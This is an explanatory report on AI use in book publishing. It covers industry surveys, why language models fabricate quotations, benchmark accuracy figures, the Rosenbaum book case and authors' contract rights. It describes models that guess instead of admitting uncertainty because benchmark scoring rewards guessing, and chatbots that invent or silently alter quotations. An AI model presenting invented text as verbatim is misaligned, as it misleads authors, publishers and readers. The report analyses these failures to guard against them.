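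It is hard to establish whether publishers turned to AI because of the layoffs or cut jobs because they expected to use AI. The employees' comments suggest that the cuts came first, but executives may have been more willing to make them because they expected software to take up some of the work. Internal budgets and planning documents from before the layoffs could show whether this was a factor. The dates alone are weak evidence, since executives were promoting AI at Simon & Schuster and Macmillan as early as 2024.

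Dan Sinykin, who wrote a history of how conglomerates changed American publishing, blamed executives. He told Wired that leaders of the Big Five had more in common with executives at other large companies than with their own editors, publicists and translators, and that they were testing "what they can get away with before there's a revolt". The prize contest, the Champions and NOA's party all fit this picture of pressure from above, as does Simon & Schuster's retreat after complaints.

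Friedman gave a more sympathetic explanation. Publishing work is time-consuming and pays modestly, Friedman said, so employees look for ways to save effort, and most of those Friedman knows want to spend more time on creative work and on authors. If that is right, some employees would use AI even if no manager had mentioned it. The HarperCollins editors who asked the lawyers about pasting manuscripts into AI tools may be an example, although nobody has reported whether they were curious, overworked or under pressure to find a use for the company's licences.

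## How common is AI use in book publishing?

Wired interviewed a few dozen people at five companies for its two features. The Book Industry Study Group (BISG), an American trade association, and its Canadian counterpart, BookNet Canada, have surveyed far more people about AI. Their first survey, in the summer of 2025, drew 559 responses, and their second, a year later, drew 771. Anyone in the American or Canadian book trade could take part, including publishers' staff, librarians, booksellers, printers and freelancers.

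BISG's *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026) found that 63 percent of respondents said their organisation was using AI, up from 48 percent a year earlier. Individual use fell to 38 percent, from the 46 percent Publishers Weekly reported in 2025.

### Who answered

According to BISG, 48 percent of the 2025 respondents, or roughly 270 people, worked for publishers. Another 17 percent worked for libraries and 7 percent for service providers, while 14 percent worked independently as agents, editors, indexers, consultants or creators. Three quarters of the respondents were in the United States. About half had worked in the industry for at least 15 years, so the survey may have missed many of the assistants who do a publisher's routine writing.

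The 63 percent is a share of people, not organisations. If ten employees of Penguin Random House answered, the company counted ten times, while a two-person press could count at most twice. Big employers therefore affect the figure more, and they are also the most likely to use AI, so the share of publishing companies that use it is probably lower than 63 percent.

An organisation also counts as using AI if only one department does. A publisher whose finance team summarises invoices with a chatbot would be counted the same way as one whose copywriters use it to draft every back cover.

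### Why organisational and individual use moved apart

A company can buy AI licences that few of its employees want. Literatur & Technologie's *KI im Buchmarkt 2026* (2026), a German blog post about the second survey, reports that at organisations with more than 100 staff, management drove the adoption of AI in 61 percent of cases and teams in only 10 percent. Many employees described unspoken pressure to use the tools without proper training or a clear idea of what they were for. HarperCollins staff told Wired much the same about their company's licences.

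Some workers' views on AI already conflicted with their employers' policies in 2025. Brooke Horn, BISG's membership and operations manager, said that some survey respondents who opposed AI had written that "my organization is stipulating that this is part of our workflow now". Others liked using AI but worked for employers that banned it. In that survey, 31 percent of individual respondents were ethically opposed to AI.

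The definition of individual use may also explain part of the fall. Sutton (2026), in *Industrie du livre en Amérique du Nord*, a French trade report on the results, describes the 38 percent as individual use without supervision by an employer. If respondents understood the question that way, an editor who switched from a personal ChatGPT account to the company's licensed version of Claude would no longer have been counted as an individual user, even if they used AI as much as before.

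Some of the rise in organisational use could come from employees learning about tools their company already had. In 2025, 48 percent of respondents said their organisation used AI and 34 percent said it did not use it in any area. The remaining 18 percent presumably did not know or gave some other answer. When a company announces an AI policy or holds a training session, some of those respondents can start answering "yes".

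A change in who responded could explain much of the fall in individual use. Among freelance creators in the 2026 survey, 90 percent of authors, 80 percent of translators and 75 percent of illustrators said they avoided AI completely, according to Literatur & Technologie. BookNet Canada listed writers and illustrators among the people it wanted to hear from in its invitation, *AI use across the North American book industry survey 2026* (2026), which the Writers' Union of Canada posted on its website.

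A fairly small number of additional freelancers could have lowered the rate of individual use. The second survey had 771 respondents, 212 more than the first. If 559 of them used AI at the 2025 rate of 46 percent, the other 212 would have needed a rate of about 17 percent, close to the rates for translators and illustrators, to bring the total down to 38 percent. The rate could then have fallen without anyone giving up AI. The organisational figure would have changed little, because most freelancers have no employer to report on.

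This arithmetic does not establish that the extra respondents were freelancers. Comparing the same group, such as editors at large publishers, in both years would be a much better test of whether people had stopped using AI.

The organisers also changed the questionnaire. Quill and Quire's *Survey on AI use in book industry aims to capture overview* (2026) reported that the new version listed more types of AI, including agents and "vibe coding" (having AI write software from a plain-language description), and let people give more nuanced answers. Nataly Alarcón of BookNet Canada told the magazine that the results from the two years would still be comparable. Longer lists of options usually prompt people to remember more uses. This could have raised the organisational figure a little, but it would not explain why the individual figure fell.

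The rise in organisational use is the more believable of the two changes because it is larger, at 15 percentage points, and because official data show the same trend in the wider economy. Statistics Canada's *Analysis in Brief* found that the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or deliver services rose from 12.2 percent in 2025 to 19.2 percent in 2026.

### Large and small organisations

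AI use is more common at larger organisations. In 2026, 88 percent of respondents at organisations with more than 100 employees said their organisation used AI, compared with 64 percent at those with 51 to 100 employees and about 42 percent at those with two to ten. Many of the smallest businesses had ruled out using AI.

For publishers of all sizes, the figure was 61 percent. For libraries it was 71 percent, although librarians had voiced the strongest opposition to AI the year before. Only 11 percent of independent bookshops used AI, and many said they wanted to preserve human values and personal relationships with customers.

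These breakdowns are less reliable than the overall figures because each is based on fewer people. Before the survey closed, Alarcón said that describing individual sectors in detail would require a large and varied sample.

### What organisations use AI for

In 2026 the most common uses of AI were administration (56 percent of organisations and 46 percent of individual users) and marketing (54 percent and 44 percent). Data analysis, research and metadata (the categories, keywords and other details that help shops and search engines find a book) were also common uses.

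The figures for individuals must be shares of those who use AI, since only 38 percent of individuals use it at all. If the organisational figures work the same way, about a third of the respondents with an employer worked somewhere that used AI for marketing. In 2025, 29 percent of organisations used AI for marketing and 29 percent for administration, according to BookNet Canada's *Results from the AI use across the North American book industry survey*. These figures look much lower, but they may be shares of all respondents, so they don't show that AI marketing nearly doubled in a year.

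Marketing also involves more than writing copy. A publisher might use AI to choose which readers see an advertisement, resize images or sort newsletter subscribers, and none of these uses could put a false quotation on a book jacket. Based on the survey, many large publishers probably use AI in their marketing departments, but the survey gives no estimate of how many back covers were written by AI.

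It is harder to tell how much editors use AI. The blog Literatur & Technologie says manuscripts and editing are off-limits in practice, yet editorial work was among the four most common organisational uses in 2025. "Editorial" probably covered tasks that people do not think of as editing a manuscript, such as summarising submissions or checking a bibliography, though the industry could also have pulled back within a year. Neither the blog's description nor the 2025 ranking is strong evidence about whether AI was behind the odd revisions some authors received.

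The blog may not be fully reliable. It reports that concern about intellectual property rose from 44 to 85 percent in a year, but BISG's own figure for copyright concerns in 2025 was 86 percent. The blogger may have compared answers to two different questions.

### Tools, policies and training

In 2025 fewer than 30 percent of organisations had an official AI policy, and only 27 percent used closed or enterprise tools. Horn cautioned that some respondents may not have known what those terms meant or what their employer had bought. BISG says larger organisations have since increasingly developed policies, training and controlled ways of using AI.

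According to Literatur & Technologie, 61 percent of organisations used enterprise tools by 2026, though this figure may count only organisations that use AI. Among individual users, 57 percent used freely available tools such as ChatGPT or Claude, and 12 percent used private accounts without safeguards. Even a publisher with a good enterprise licence can therefore have employees who paste text into a chatbot through a personal account.

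Between 30 and 45 percent of organisations with more than ten employees offered training. Smaller ones barely reached 10 percent.

At large organisations, 34 percent of employees did not know how their employer protected intellectual property from AI. This should worry authors more than the overall rate of use, because an editor who does not know the rules may break them by accident and cannot reliably tell an agent what will happen to a manuscript.

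German publishers have reported similar gaps. In a winter 2025–26 survey by the Börsenverein, the German book trade association, 31 percent had a binding written policy on AI, and another 9 percent had one in some departments. They did better on training, which 55 percent gave their staff in 2025. Nearly half used AI in marketing or planned to. That survey had only 196 responses, but all came from publishers.

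### Do the tools save time?

BISG found that 72 percent of professional AI users said the technology had improved their efficiency or productivity. If those users are the 38 percent of respondents who use AI as individuals, about 27 percent of all respondents reported an improvement. The 72 percent figure leaves out people who tried a chatbot, found it useless and stopped, so it makes the tools look better than they would if BISG had asked everyone who ever tried them.

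Literatur & Technologie adds that 28 percent complained that corrections and rework cancelled out the benefit. This figure and the share of users who saw an improvement add up to 100 percent, so the 28 percent may be all the users who saw no improvement, or the match may be a coincidence. Sutton also mentions respondents who stressed the time needed to correct the AI's errors and train staff.

People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. They see a chatbot produce a finished page in seconds and can easily forget the half hour they spent rewording the request and fixing the result. Few people time themselves writing a letter with and without AI, so most respondents were probably reporting an impression.

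Even an accurate estimate of time saved would not measure the quality of the copy. Suppose a copywriter now writes a book's description in one hour instead of three, but uses two quotations from a chatbot without checking them. If neither is in the novel, the copywriter can still truthfully report a gain in productivity. That answer doesn't include the hours the author, agent and editor then spend sorting out the mistake, which the copywriter may never hear about.

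A publisher could measure both speed and quality fairly easily. It could assign forthcoming novels at random to copywriters working with or without AI and record the hours they took. Someone who did not know which method was used could then check every quotation and plot detail against the final text. The total hours would have to include checking and correction.

The respondents did not treat efficiency as decisive. They were much more likely to favour staying informed about AI than adopting it more widely, and 89 percent had doubts about the accuracy of AI-generated content. That figure measures concern, not actual errors, but it suggests that many people in the industry know AI-generated copy needs checking.

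### What the surveys can show about the Big Five

Both surveys were opt-in, meaning that people chose to answer an open invitation. Researchers therefore cannot calculate how far the results are likely to be from the truth, as they could if they had picked people at random. Collecting more responses does not solve this problem if the people who volunteer are unrepresentative.

The direction of any bias is unclear. Bartek (2026), in *BISG and BookNet Canada Launch the 2026 AI in the Book Industry*, invited people who were "all in on AI, all out, or somewhere in between". Enthusiasts and opponents both had a reason to spend ten minutes on the survey, and people without strong feelings were probably the most likely to skip it.

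Responses were anonymous, so the results can't be used to compare the Big Five or to tell what any one of them does. All five have far more than 100 employees, but so do many library systems, distributors and printers, which the 88 percent figure also covers. Statistics Canada found AI use at only 27.8 percent of businesses of that size. It asked a narrower question and surveyed every industry, including many that involve far less writing, so the gap does not mean BISG's figure is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat 88 percent as precise.

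For the Big Five, the surveys are more useful for checking the anonymous accounts than for establishing whether the companies use AI, which Simon & Schuster has confirmed and Macmillan has not disputed. They support the employees' accounts most strongly, because people at many organisations independently described managers pushing AI on unenthusiastic staff. These respondents had answered by July, three months before Wired's features appeared, so they cannot have been repeating what they had read there. Some of Wired's sources may also have filled in the survey, but a few dozen people could not account for much of a sample of 771.

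The figures give less support to the authors' accounts. Large publishers probably use chatbots to write marketing copy routinely, so an author who suspects this needs less evidence to be believed than if AI use were rare. But the figures also make it easier to blame AI for an ordinary human mistake.

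## Why would an AI tool invent quotations from a novel?

A language model writes a quotation the same way it writes anything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the user's request and any attached documents to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. An opening quotation mark changes which tokens are likely to follow, but it doesn't switch the procedure from composing text to copying it.

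Suppose a copywriter preparing the back cover of an imaginary novel, *The Tide Clerk*, asks a chatbot for "three striking lines from this book". Whether the lines are real depends mostly on how much of the novel is in the chatbot's input.

### With only a title or a synopsis

The request calls for a list, so the model's answer is likely to begin with a number and a quotation mark. By far the most likely text to follow is a short, literary-sounding sentence, and the synopsis makes words like "sea" and "brother" more likely. The model might write, "The sea keeps its own accounts." This fits the theme, and a reader would probably believe it was a real quotation. But the novel's sentences had no influence on it, because they were not in the input, and an unpublished novel is normally not in the training data either.

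The tool could say that it doesn't have the text, as chatbots often do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess instead because of two stages of their training. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare the task of writing valid statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a high probability, and as false if it doesn't. If the model sorts badly, it must also write falsehoods. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, they prove that

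error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

The sorting test contains equal numbers of valid and false statements, so guessing gets about half of them wrong. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of close to 100 percent.

Sorting valid statements from errors is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but hopeless when the facts are arbitrary, as with strangers' birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of the time, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A line from an unseen novel is harder to get right, because a birthday has only 364 wrong answers, while the number of plausible sentences that are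 not in *The Tide Clerk* is practically unlimited.

In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model to give more useful and accurate answers, and they judge their progress largely by benchmarks. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used right-or-wrong scoring that gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong guess scores no worse than admitting uncertainty, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right, a threshold that a line made up from a synopsis would not meet.

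Academic references, like quotations, have a predictable form and exact content. A fake reference, like a good fake quotation, has all the right parts in the right order. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a benchmark that collected 331,809 references from language models and found that 50.29 percent were invalid.

If a novel has been out for years, the model may have been trained on it but can still get the wording slightly wrong. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how likely Llama 2, an older model from Meta, was to reproduce passages from public-domain books. For one passage of *Orlando*, the chance of an exact match was less than 0.1 percent, but the chance of a version within five small edits was about 41 percent. A publisher preparing a paperback or an anniversary edition could easily get lines like that, with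 errors only the author would notice. For a bestselling author, the model might also supply a real line from an earlier book.

### With the whole manuscript

If the copywriter attaches the novel, its sentences are in the input and strongly affect the probability of each new token, so the model will copy most lines correctly. But more common wording still has some probability at every step, and the model can choose it over the author's. If the novel contains the sentence "The harbour kept its books in salt and never once balanced them," the model might drop "once" or change "kept its books" to the more common "kept its secrets". It might also join the sentence to a good phrase from ten pages later, or give the narrator's words to the heroine.

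Kalai and colleagues include a test of this sort, in which they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", so the answer was in the question. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three". DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and reliably counted one D. Better models can therefore eliminate mistakes about text they are given, but no improvement in the model will let it recover a novel's sentences from a synopsis.

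Longer texts make the task harder. A 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on trap questions about things the supplied documents never mentioned. With 32,000 tokens of text, seven of the 35 models gave invented answers less than 10 percent of the time. With 128,000 tokens, five of 26 did, and with 200,000 tokens none did. Many of the models were small or are now old, so the figures probably overstate the problem with current ones. Still, a copywriter can accidentally ask a trap question, such as a request for the line in which the heroine forgives her father when the novel has no such line.

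The journalist Rosenbaum had encountered this problem before anyone exposed the false quotations in his book *The Future of Truth*. Lasica (2026) reported in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, an interview published on the day of the book's release, that Rosenbaum would often give ChatGPT a transcript, ask for five good quotes and get some that were not in the transcript. When he objected, the chatbot apologised and asked whether he wanted real quotes.

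A reporter lost a job over a similar mistake in early 2026. Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, was writing about a blog post by engineer Scott Shambaugh. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, Edwards described trying a Claude-based tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material". The tool refused because the post described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. The article appeared on 13 February with invented quotations, even though the blog post was not particularly long and Edwards had set out to get exact words. Ars Technica took the article down two days later and then fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

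A chatbot can also alter a quotation that was correct. If a copywriter pastes in a finished description and asks for something punchier, the model may rewrite the words inside the quotation marks along with everything else. Rosenbaum blames some of his book's errors on this, recalling that AI "fixed" quotations during editing. A copywriter who checked every line before the final edit, but not after it, would miss the change.

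### With passages from a search

Some tools split a long document into sections, search for those that seem relevant to the request and give the model only those. The user may not be able to tell, because the screen shows an attached file whether the model received all of it or only parts.

The search can miss the right section. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested search methods on 222 questions, each drawn from a known section of a medical guideline. A common method, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers and looks for the closest match, included the right section among its top five results for 79.7 percent of the questions. Keyword search did so for 72.5 percent. The best result was 93.2 percent, when a language model chose from summaries of the sections.

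Unlike those questions, a request for "striking lines" doesn't name a subject to search for. A striking line rarely contains the word "striking" or anything close to it in meaning, so the search might return a scene in which a clock strikes, or a mostly arbitrary handful of pages. If the copywriter wants six lines and the pages contain only two good ones, the model has the same incentive to invent the other four as it had to fill gaps in the synopsis.

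Splitting a novel into sections also removes context. A section that begins in the middle of a conversation may not show who is speaking, so the model may credit a real line to the wrong character. If the search covers a whole folder, it could return an early draft or a reader's report that paraphrases the novel.

The public accounts of the bestselling author's complaint don't make clear which of these situations applied, or whether the copywriter took the quotations from an AI tool.

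### How accurately do current models quote?

Two tests from the second half of 2026 measured how well models quote documents they are given. Both used medical texts, which are easier to grade than fiction but also require copying words exactly.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to answer 222 questions and support each claim with a short quotation, copied word for word. A program then looked for each quotation in the section the model had cited, ignoring differences in formatting and accepting ellipses.

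Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 100 percent, rounded to one decimal place, on 1,065 and 682 quotations respectively. Most of the others scored between 94 and 99 percent. Three small, cheap models did much worse, with GLM-4.7 Flash at 78.8 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69.0 percent and GPT-4.1 mini at 66.2 percent. These figures don't separate invented quotations from slightly altered ones or genuine ones credited to the wrong section.

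Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, did separate some of these. They gave six models 67 questions based on real ones from vets, along with up to ten research papers per question. The models produced more than 12,000 excerpts, averaging 128 characters. A program looked for exact matches, and a language model then sorted the excerpts that didn't match into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and inventions. The language model agreed with human judgment on 89 of 100 examples, so small differences between the six models mean little.

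Exact matches ranged from 93.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 41.5 percent for Mistral Small 4, but most of the failures were harmless. GPT-5.4 quoted exactly only 80.2 percent of the time, largely because it often shortened passages with ellipses. When Kartáč and colleagues allowed for ellipses and formatting, its wording was correct 96.5 percent of the time, close to the 97.4 percent that Zhang and colleagues found for the same model.

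A faithful paraphrase may be harmless in a vet's answer, but it is a misquotation when it appears in quotation marks on a book jacket. Five of the six models paraphrased about three times as often as they invented quotations, or more, and Mistral Small 4 also paraphrased more often than it invented. So if the tool had the manuscript, a wrong line in marketing copy is more likely to be a reworded sentence than a made-up one.

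These tests probably overstate the tools' accuracy in some ways. The instructions required exact quotations, which a hurried copywriter may forget to request. Zhang and colleagues also supplied only a few relevant sections, far less text than a novel, and describe their set-up as close to a best case. But neither test included the strongest models on sale in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

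It would be surprising for a leading 2026 model to invent several quotations in the same piece of copy if a publisher's staff had given it the full text and asked for exact quotations. The false quotations would be easier to explain if the staff had supplied only a synopsis, used a cheap model, or rewritten the copy later. They may also have used an older tool, since a publisher may write a novel's copy many months before publication.

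### From one quotation to six

Small error rates add up when copy uses several quotations. Suppose 1 quotation in 20 is wrong and a novel's back cover and advertisements use six. Each has a 95 percent chance of being right, so the chance that all six are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times, or about 74 percent. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26, or about 26 percent.

The 1 in 20 figure is an illustration, but it falls within the range Kartáč and colleagues measured. The table shows the same calculation for their results, counting paraphrases as errors.

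| Model | Right words | Faithful paraphrase | Invented or untraceable | Chance of an error in six quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 93.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.0% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 43% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62.1% | 23.4% | 14.5% | 94% |

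The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, which may not be true. A copywriter who supplies only a synopsis could get six false quotations, while a colleague who attaches the manuscript gets none. If 1 piece of copy in 20 had six wrong quotations and the rest had none, 5 percent of quotations would still be wrong, but only 5 percent of books would be affected instead of 26 percent.

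A large publisher would also see errors that an individual user might never see. If it published 500 new books a year and used six quotations for each, it would print 3,000 quotations. Even at the lowest rate of invention in the table, 0.2 percent, about six would be false.

### Checking a quotation against the manuscript

Invented quotations are easy to catch. The publisher has the final text of the novel as a file, so someone can search it for each quotation before the copy goes out. Six searches take a few minutes, and the person doing them needn't have read the book.

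A plain search can miss an accurate quotation. Typeset text usually has curly quotation marks and long dashes where a chatbot's answer may have straight marks and hyphens, and a line break can put a stray space or hyphen in the middle of a sentence. Before comparing the two texts, Zhang and colleagues used a program to put both in lower case, replace curly marks and dashes with plain ones, and reduce any run of spaces to a single space. A publisher could have a similar program written in an afternoon. Without one, an employee whose search finds nothing can try a distinctive phrase of three or four words, then compare the whole sentence with the page.

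Quotations with ellipses need more careful checking. The program split a quotation at each ellipsis, ignored any piece shorter than ten characters, and checked that at least two pieces remained and appeared in the section in the right order. That works for a short section of a medical guideline, but in a whole novel it would accept "I loved my brother … and I let him drown" even if the halves came from chapters 2 and 30 and different people spoke them. A publisher's version should require the pieces to come from the same paragraph, or at least the same page. Someone should also read the omitted words, in case leaving them out changes the meaning.

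An exact search only shows that the words are in the book. It won't show that the copy gives a real line to the wrong character or reveals the ending, that the character was lying or joking, or that the novelist was quoting a poem. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in medical answers. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. Whoever runs the search should therefore read the page around each result, and the author should also see the copy.

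Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's quotations is unreliable. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot citations in legal documents that pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Most of these examples included word-for-word quotations. In the better of two set-ups, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 51.5 percent of the wrong citations. GPT-4o mini caught 82.6 percent, but it also flagged 64.2 percent of the correct ones. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the same subject, and they could accept an invented line from *The Tide Clerk* for the same reason.

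A publisher could also use a tool that cannot alter the words it quotes. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. A model decides where each passage begins and ends, and the software copies it. On a scale where 100 means choosing exactly the same words as human experts, the paper's best model scored 53.6 and the best general-purpose language model scored 48.7. Even with imperfect selection, this approach suits marketing copy, because a copywriter can spot a dull line more easily than a false one.

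### *The Future of Truth*

Rosenbaum's book is the best-documented recent case of AI-generated quotations getting through a publisher's checks. An imprint of BenBella Books, an independent company, published it on 12 May 2026, and Simon & Schuster distributed it. Five days later, New York Times reporter Ben Mullin asked Rosenbaum for the source of one quotation, and within two days the story was on the paper's front page.

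The Times found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of the story, shows that they went wrong in different ways:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher "never said" a remark comparing an AI language model to a mirror.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations from her book *How Emotions Are Made* were not in it, and that they were also wrong about the science.
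- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words that Rosenbaum quoted, but in a radio interview and not in the book he cited.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre confirmed the first half of a quotation but not the second, though he thought its ideas agreed with his work.

A checker has to search for the whole quotation. In McIntyre's case, anyone who looked up only the opening words would have found them and stopped checking. A failed search doesn't prove that a quotation was invented, though, because the words may be real and come from somewhere else, as Broussard's case shows.

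Harbinger's notes to a November podcast interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (2026), report about 20 AI-fabricated quotes, while Rosenbaum's own article reports 26 faulty ones. The larger figure may include misattributed quotations like Broussard's, though neither source explains the difference.

About 30 people worked on the book, according to Harbinger, and the editors and proofreaders did challenge citations. Rosenbaum says they caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read smoothly. This is plausible, since a model produces likely-sounding text that an editor reading for sense has no reason to question. With so many people involved, each may also have assumed that someone else had checked the originals.

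Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude, as he had disclosed in the acknowledgments, and the publisher missed the errors. These roles were the reverse of those in the bestselling author's complaint. Rosenbaum accepted responsibility for the errors.

Rosenbaum's book was also much harder to check than a novel's marketing copy. It has more than 400 citations, and an editor would have had to find books, papers and interviews to check the wording. Rosenbaum eventually paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition. A copywriter quoting a novel needs to search only one document, which the publisher already has.

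## May a publisher put an author's manuscript into an AI tool?

The answer depends mainly on the author's contract, and many contracts still in force were signed before ChatGPT was released. A publisher has a reasonable argument for using a tool that keeps the text private, and a much weaker one for pasting a novel into a public chatbot. No American court appears to have ruled on either practice.

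### What the author grants and keeps

Novelists who sign with a trade publisher normally keep the copyright and give the publisher an exclusive licence for certain uses. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Reinforces Its Position on AI Licensing* reprints a statement from December 2024 in which the Guild described the usual terms. The publisher gets the right to publish the book in print, electronic and often audio formats, along with subsidiary rights, which let it license the book to other companies for uses such as foreign editions and magazine extracts. Contracts typically state that the author keeps any right not expressly granted.

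These terms do not mention uploading a novel to a chatbot, but they generally don't mention emailing it to a freelance copy editor or storing it on a cloud company's servers either. Everyone accepts that a publisher may do those two things, because it could hardly produce the book otherwise. A publisher would argue that using an AI tool to write the back cover is another necessary step in producing the book. An author would reply that copywriters wrote back covers without AI for a century, so the upload is convenient but not necessary.

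The Guild has partly accepted the publishers' position. It conceded that the right to reproduce a book for publication "could include certain internal AI uses to make operations more efficient". It said this in passing, while arguing that publishers may not license books to AI companies for training without the author's permission. But a publisher's lawyer would probably quote the concession because the Guild represents authors. The Guild gave no examples, so it can still object to particular uses.

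A 2001 case gives some idea of how courts read a contract that predates a technology. Random House tried to stop Rosetta Books from selling e-books of novels by Kurt Vonnegut, William Styron and Robert B. Parker. Its contracts gave it the right to publish the novels "in book form". A federal judge in New York found that this probably did not cover e-books and refused an injunction, and the appeals court upheld the decision. Authors could cite the case against a publisher that claimed AI training rights under an old contract. It helps them less against a copywriter's upload, because the copywriter is using the manuscript to sell an edition that the contract already covers, whereas e-books were a new product.

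Academic authors are often in a worse position because their publishers may take the whole copyright. The publisher can then copy the work as it likes, unless the contract reserves some rights for the author. Josh Bernoff, in *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts*, says academic publishers are the most likely to claim every right they can think of, and tells authors to be especially wary of them.

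### Could an upload infringe copyright?

Copyright gives the author control over copying, and an upload puts a copy of the novel on the AI company's servers. If the contract doesn't permit that copy, the author has at least some basis for an infringement claim. The Authors Guild (2026) warned in April that putting a work or an author's personal information into an AI system without permission "may constitute a violation of the author's copyright or right of privacy".

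This is compatible with the Guild's earlier concession if the contract permits some internal uses. The main concern is what the AI company may do with its copy. An enterprise licence usually limits this strictly, but a consumer chatbot's terms may allow training, and a publisher can't grant a right that the author has kept. The same concern arises in academic publishing. *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships* (West, 2026) examines the AI policies of five major academic publishers, including their choice between private and public platforms and the risk of transferring rights unintentionally.

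If the employee had switched training off, the publisher would have a stronger case. It could also plead fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The publisher could argue that it copied the novel only to help sell it, which hardly damages the market. But the use is commercial, the employee copied the whole book, and courts protect unpublished fiction more strongly than published nonfiction. Rulings on whether AI companies may train on books would not settle the matter, because writing a back cover is a very different use.

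The privacy claim looks weaker. Nobody should put an author's home address or bank details into a public chatbot, but American privacy law varies by state, and the traditional claim over private facts applies only if someone has made them widely known. Text in one employee's chat history normally hasn't reached many people. A contract can protect personal information more reliably than the general law does.

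The courts may not get a test case soon. The Authors Guild's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists its lawsuits and campaigns, including its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over training, but no case about a publisher's own use of AI. Before suing, an author would have to find out that the publisher had uploaded the manuscript. American authors must also register their copyright before they can sue, and if the upload happened while the novel was unpublished and unregistered, they generally can't claim statutory damages. A court can award these without proof of loss, up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Without them, the author has to prove how much money they lost or the publisher made from the upload, which may be very little.

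Publishers usually register a novel around the time it comes out, after they have written much of the marketing copy, and some never register it. In August 2026 the Guild published survey results on these failures and added registration requirements to its model contract.

### The clauses of April 2026

The Guild issued its statement on 16 April and updated it on 22 April. It was responding to reports that people in publishing were putting manuscripts into public chatbots to produce summaries, assessments and marketing copy. The statement gave no figures, and Friedman argued in September that writers' online panic about AI bore little resemblance to what was happening at agencies and publishers. Publishers almost certainly knew the Guild's position, though, since Hershberger's (2026) *AG Recommends New Contract Language on Uploading Manuscripts to AI Tools* covered it the next day in the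 trade newsletter Publishers Lunch.

The Guild wanted editors, agents and anyone else with access to a manuscript to get the author's written permission before putting it into a public chatbot, and to opt out of training if they used one. It wanted publishers to close off ("sandbox") their internal systems so that no AI company could train on the manuscripts. To make some of these requests binding, the Guild drafted two clauses for authors to propose.

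Under the uploading clause, the publisher may not upload the book or the author's personal information to "consumer-facing AI systems" unless the author agrees in writing or another part of the contract allows it. The clause covers uploads for purposes such as summaries, assessments and marketing copy. If the author agrees, the publisher must make sure that outside AI companies do not train on the manuscript.

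The editing clause bars the publisher from using AI to "substantially edit" the manuscript, but its heading confusingly refers to "substantive" editing. Editors use "substantive" for work on plot, structure and style rather than punctuation, whereas "substantially" suggests a large amount of editing of any kind. Rewriting one crucial scene, for example, would be substantive editing but might not be substantial. The April statement was stricter and recommended no AI editing beyond basic spelling and grammar checks.

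Both clauses have to fit with a more general one that the Authors Guild recommends for every trade contract. Under that clause, the author keeps all rights to use the book for AI training or in AI outputs unless the contract expressly grants them, but the publisher may use the book without the author's consent in "internal AI-powered tools" in the normal course of its operations. In a press release, the Guild called this a "narrow carveout" for routine marketing, advertising and searchability. The clause's wording is broader, because it gives those purposes only as examples and doesn't define "internal". The Guild tells authors that they will probably have to accept the exception but should keep it tightly limited, which would require changing the Guild's own wording.

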